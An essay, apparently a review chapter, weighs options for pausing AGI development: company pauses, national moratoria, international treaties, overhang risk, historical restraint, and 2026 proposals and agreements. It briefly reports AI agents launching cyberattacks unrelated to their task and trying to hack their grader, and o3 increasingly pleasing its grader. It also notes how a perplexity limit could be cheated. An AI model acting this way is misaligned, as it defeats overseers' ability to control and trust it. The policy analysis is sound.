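| | A developer spends its lead | A government imposes a moratorium | States agree on a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | One company | One government | Every state that could host a leading developer |
| How long it can last | Until a competitor catches up | Until the law changes or foreign developers catch up | No fixed limit |
| Who checks | The company, or outsiders it lets in | Regulators and courts | Inspectors who track chips and visit data centres |
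| How it ends | By itself | The government lifts it | The states lift it, or enough of them break it |

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause. This needs no new regulator, and the pause is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is clear by then, the competitor may agree to stop too. The drawback is that the pause would be short. He writes that it is unclear who is ahead at present, and that any lead is only a few months.

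A delay of a few months could still help at the right moment. In Bostrom's four-stage scenario, safety work on a finished AGI at first reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year. A developer with a three-month lead could then lower a 50 percent risk to about 37 percent before anyone caught up. Lowering the risk to 26 percent would take 1.3 years, which is longer than any lead he describes.

Outsiders also need a way to check that the developer is using the time for safety. Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check that it keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what such evaluators could track: how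 much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The last would show whether a company that claimed to be pausing for safety had moved its computing power to safety research.

Openness of this kind has a drawback in a race. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's successive models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. But in the racing model, teams that can see a rival close behind take fewer precautions.

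Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, and notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. He also points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason to give someone outside the companies the power to act on what evaluators find.

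A government can stop every company in its territory at once, so that none gains from another's caution. It can also permit agreements that companies may be unable to make on their own, since competition law often forbids rivals from jointly holding back their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

A national moratorium doesn't bind developers abroad, so its useful length depends on how far ahead the country is. Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead with export controls while it seeks an agreement on safety with China. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

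A government could let developers proceed if they meet a safety standard, instead of banning development. Bostrom thinks that this might be better in theory but that officials could struggle to write the standard precisely enough. He is probably right, because nobody yet knows what evidence would show that an AGI is safe. Amodei, who calls a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", has outlined an American law that relies on several weaker measures. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would limit how fast companies may advance and how far AI may take over the work of improving itself. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

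An international prohibition that also covered military projects would leave no rival to catch up, so the pause could last as long as the states wanted. It would also need the most checking, because each state would suspect the others of cheating. Bostrom suggests a smaller agreement if American and Chinese projects are nearly tied and close to building dangerous systems. Neither could safely pause alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. This should be fairly easy, and far easier than confirming that a training run is harmless, because an idle data centre uses much less electricity than a busy one.

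### What could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but does not estimate how likely any of them is. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would help. Similarly, if warnings lead to no pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them.

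Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. He compares studying AI risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what happens when developers don't.

A pause could also change who develops AI. Bostrom fears that development would go underground, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. If the law exempted national security, work would shift from civilian companies to the military. He expects this shift to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research, and to make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI.

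In the opening example, the team was better off holding back only if the chance that a careless rival would launch in the meantime was below about 38 percent. A moratorium that stopped the careful developers and drove the work elsewhere could raise the chance above that threshold, and it would then be harmful even if every company at home obeyed it.

Enforcement creates another danger. To prevent a forbidden training run, governments have to know who owns powerful chips and what they are doing with them, and Bostrom worries that the necessary controls could push the world toward totalitarianism. The controls have to become more intrusive if research continues. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a dangerous system today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it takes about 100, and inspectors have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses. In Bostrom's extreme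 case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous AI on consumer hardware, and then nobody can enforce the pause. Governments could try to ban the research as well, but then they would have to monitor what researchers write and discuss.

A pause may also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. People often give far more weight to something bad happening now than to the same thing happening later. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Someone who discounted the future at a steady rate would behave like this only if the rate were about 50 percent a minute. Leaders might likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived.

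This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy enough to want to wait a few more decades. When those decades have passed, their successors will have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body. A worldwide prohibition is therefore the surest way to stop careless rivals, but also the kind of delay most likely to become permanent.

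Most of the other dangers Bostrom lists are political. For example, regulation might create paperwork without making anything safer, or AI companies might close ranks and push safety researchers aside. But not all 14 dangers could happen together, since a moratorium that fails because the work moves abroad won't also turn into a permanent worldwide ban. Bostrom accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research as an alternative.

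### Whether progress would catch up afterwards

A more technical objection, the overhang argument, is that methods and chips could build up during a pause, and AI may then advance explosively once the pause ends. Bostrom thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people wouldn't have had the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that almost every way of slowing AI causes some overhang. A company that moves computers to safety research can move them back, and one that delays releases builds up a stock of more capable models. Unused methods may also leak or be stolen, which helps other developers. But Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

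A simple calculation shows when that would happen. Suppose that methods build up during a pause at a share k of the normal rate of progress, and that developers use them all as soon as it ends. A pause of T years gives researchers T more years for safety work. But the jump at the end takes k × T years off the later period, in which they could have studied stronger models as these appeared. Let a be the value of a year of safety work during the pause, and b the value of a year of it while models are improving. The pause helps if a × T is greater than b × k × T, which means

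a / b > k.

If progress builds up at half the normal rate during a pause, a two-year pause takes one year off the later period, when models are improving again. The pause is worthwhile as long as researchers achieve more than half as much in a year with frozen models as in a year with improving ones. This threshold is the same however long the pause lasts.

If Amodei is right about 2023, a was close to zero then, and even a small overhang would have made a pause harmful. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn fastest when they first have a real AGI to study, a may be larger than b at that point, in which case a pause would make the launch safer even if methods built up at the full rate. The calculation leaves out the danger of the jump itself, which would give people less time to notice something going wrong. Lifting the limits gradually would reduce that danger and give back some of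 the lost time.

Nobody has paused AI development worldwide, so the overhang argument has not been tested directly. But recent models provide some evidence that unused potential can build up. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how far off those predictions are. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a ban on better pretraining would not have prevented it.

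The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares a pause with steady progress, and progress without a pause hasn't been steady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Any overhang from a one-year pause in 2023 would probably have been small compared with the jump that came anyway.

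The same figures suggest that an overhang could build up much faster now, though they cover only one company and one kind of text. How fast depends on what causes the acceleration, which Amodei attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a pause that stops companies from training better models also stops them from getting better AI systems to do research, so methods should build up more slowly than the recent trend implies. Companies could still use their existing models to invent methods.

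A limit on computing power alone would not prevent this. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently rather than having more of them. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict progress in training methods as well as the largest training runs.

### Technologies that people have held back

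A pause could fail in many ways, but Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people worried about AI gave up on the idea too quickly. They were willing to consider building a godlike machine that would save the world, yet thought it unrealistic to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Grace wants them to be equally ambitious about both. She has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thinks the first guess should be a strong "probably".

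Grace's main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. The scientists who first recombined DNA organised a moratorium, then drew up guidelines that allowed some experiments and prohibited others. Without any explicit agreement, countries have made little use of human cloning or genetic changes to human embryos, although these techniques might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace also mentions nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering.

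In another of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, or about 15 million over 30 years. A vaccine might have failed or prevented only some of those deaths, but the case shows that regulators can keep a ban in place for decades while people die. It supports both Grace's claim that restraint is possible and Bostrom's worry about pauses that don't end.

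Grace also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Such a delay is hard to imagine in AI today. Grace was writing in December 2022, before most of the current investment, and Karpf reports that Anthropic now boasts of a possible $30 trillion market.

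She is more persuasive when she argues that coordination doesn't always require a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody has any reason to. If an unaligned superintelligence would kill its makers, and they knew it, they would likewise have no reason to build one.

Ordinary measures can also slow a field down. People can persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to stop, or companies can agree in advance which results would make them halt a line of work. Scientists can publish less, as Leo Szilard and other physicists did in the 1940s to avoid helping Germany's nuclear research. Some policies slow AI without being meant to. Bostrom's examples are taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers.

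The argument about useless machines has a gap, because two teams may both understand the danger and still launch if each expects the other to. But people do respond to evidence of danger. Amodei, who runs a leading AI company, says that faster progress and one incident convinced him that AI must slow down. In the incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

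The most important difference between AGI and Grace's examples is how much harm a single violation can do. Nearly all geneticists refrain from editing babies, one did it anyway, and the consequences were limited. If one careless AGI launch would kill everyone, it isn't enough for nearly all developers to hold back. Their restraint would still delay such a launch, though, and Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. In the main timing example, where a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, a five-year delay lowers it to 30 percent.

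### The current proposals

If a team delays its design, the result may be no AGI at all, a safer one later, or one built by a careless rival. Recent proposals would change the odds of these outcomes in different ways.

Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans research that brings superintelligence closer, as well as training runs of more than 10^24 computer operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times that many. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. People could keep using safe existing AI applications. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does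 not yet exist, and that better training methods could make it less effective.

The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes their suggestion that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could eventually help make the transition to superintelligence safe. MIRI's treaty would mainly remove the risk that a careless rival builds AGI during the delay. Whether it led to a safer AGI or to none would depend on whether the states ever agreed that the danger had passed.

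The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released the far shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The second condition resembles Häggström's demand for consent.

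A scientific consensus may be harder to reach. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and forecasters exchanged arguments about AI risk for months and hardly changed their estimates. If scientists kept disagreeing, the ban would continue, so the statement makes it more likely that nobody ever builds AGI. The statement would restrain a careless rival only if governments made it law.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would let development continue up to a series of shared limits, which OpenAI presents as a way to keep people in control while it continues to build more capable AI. A developer could pass each limit only by showing that it had enough safeguards, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure and wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin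 notes, the company doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

Companies that accept the limits could wait without fear that another member would overtake them, but a careless outsider still could. The proposal should also make the later launch safer, if the measure works, because companies would need better safeguards to pass each limit.

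Larsen and colleagues explain how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z might be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, as happens whenever something a model treats as impossible occurs. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would need to read the training programs and data. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal, because a flawed standard could slow progress now and companies could improve it later.

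Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He thinks the main aim should be to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better training methods, which would add to the overhang.

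If a limit on pretraining led companies to do more reinforcement learning, the systems they launched after waiting might be harder to trust than today's. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, the model did more to please its grader as this kind of training went on. Kaplan's reply doesn't reject common limits, but if he is right, a limit on pretraining would need others alongside it before anyone could rely on waiting to improve safety.

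### What governments have agreed to

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Since the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact could cover rivals that an agreement between American companies would leave out. But it is still only a proposal, and its aims would make a careless launch easier to detect but might not delay it. In December, the magazine Business Quarter reported that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI.

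Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily promised the American government that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Auditors could make a careless rival more careful, but these promises don't give a cautious team more time.

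The United States has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline can't delay a launch either, but if the two governments get used to telling each other about accidents, they may find it easier to agree on a short halt to training, with inspectors, when one is needed.
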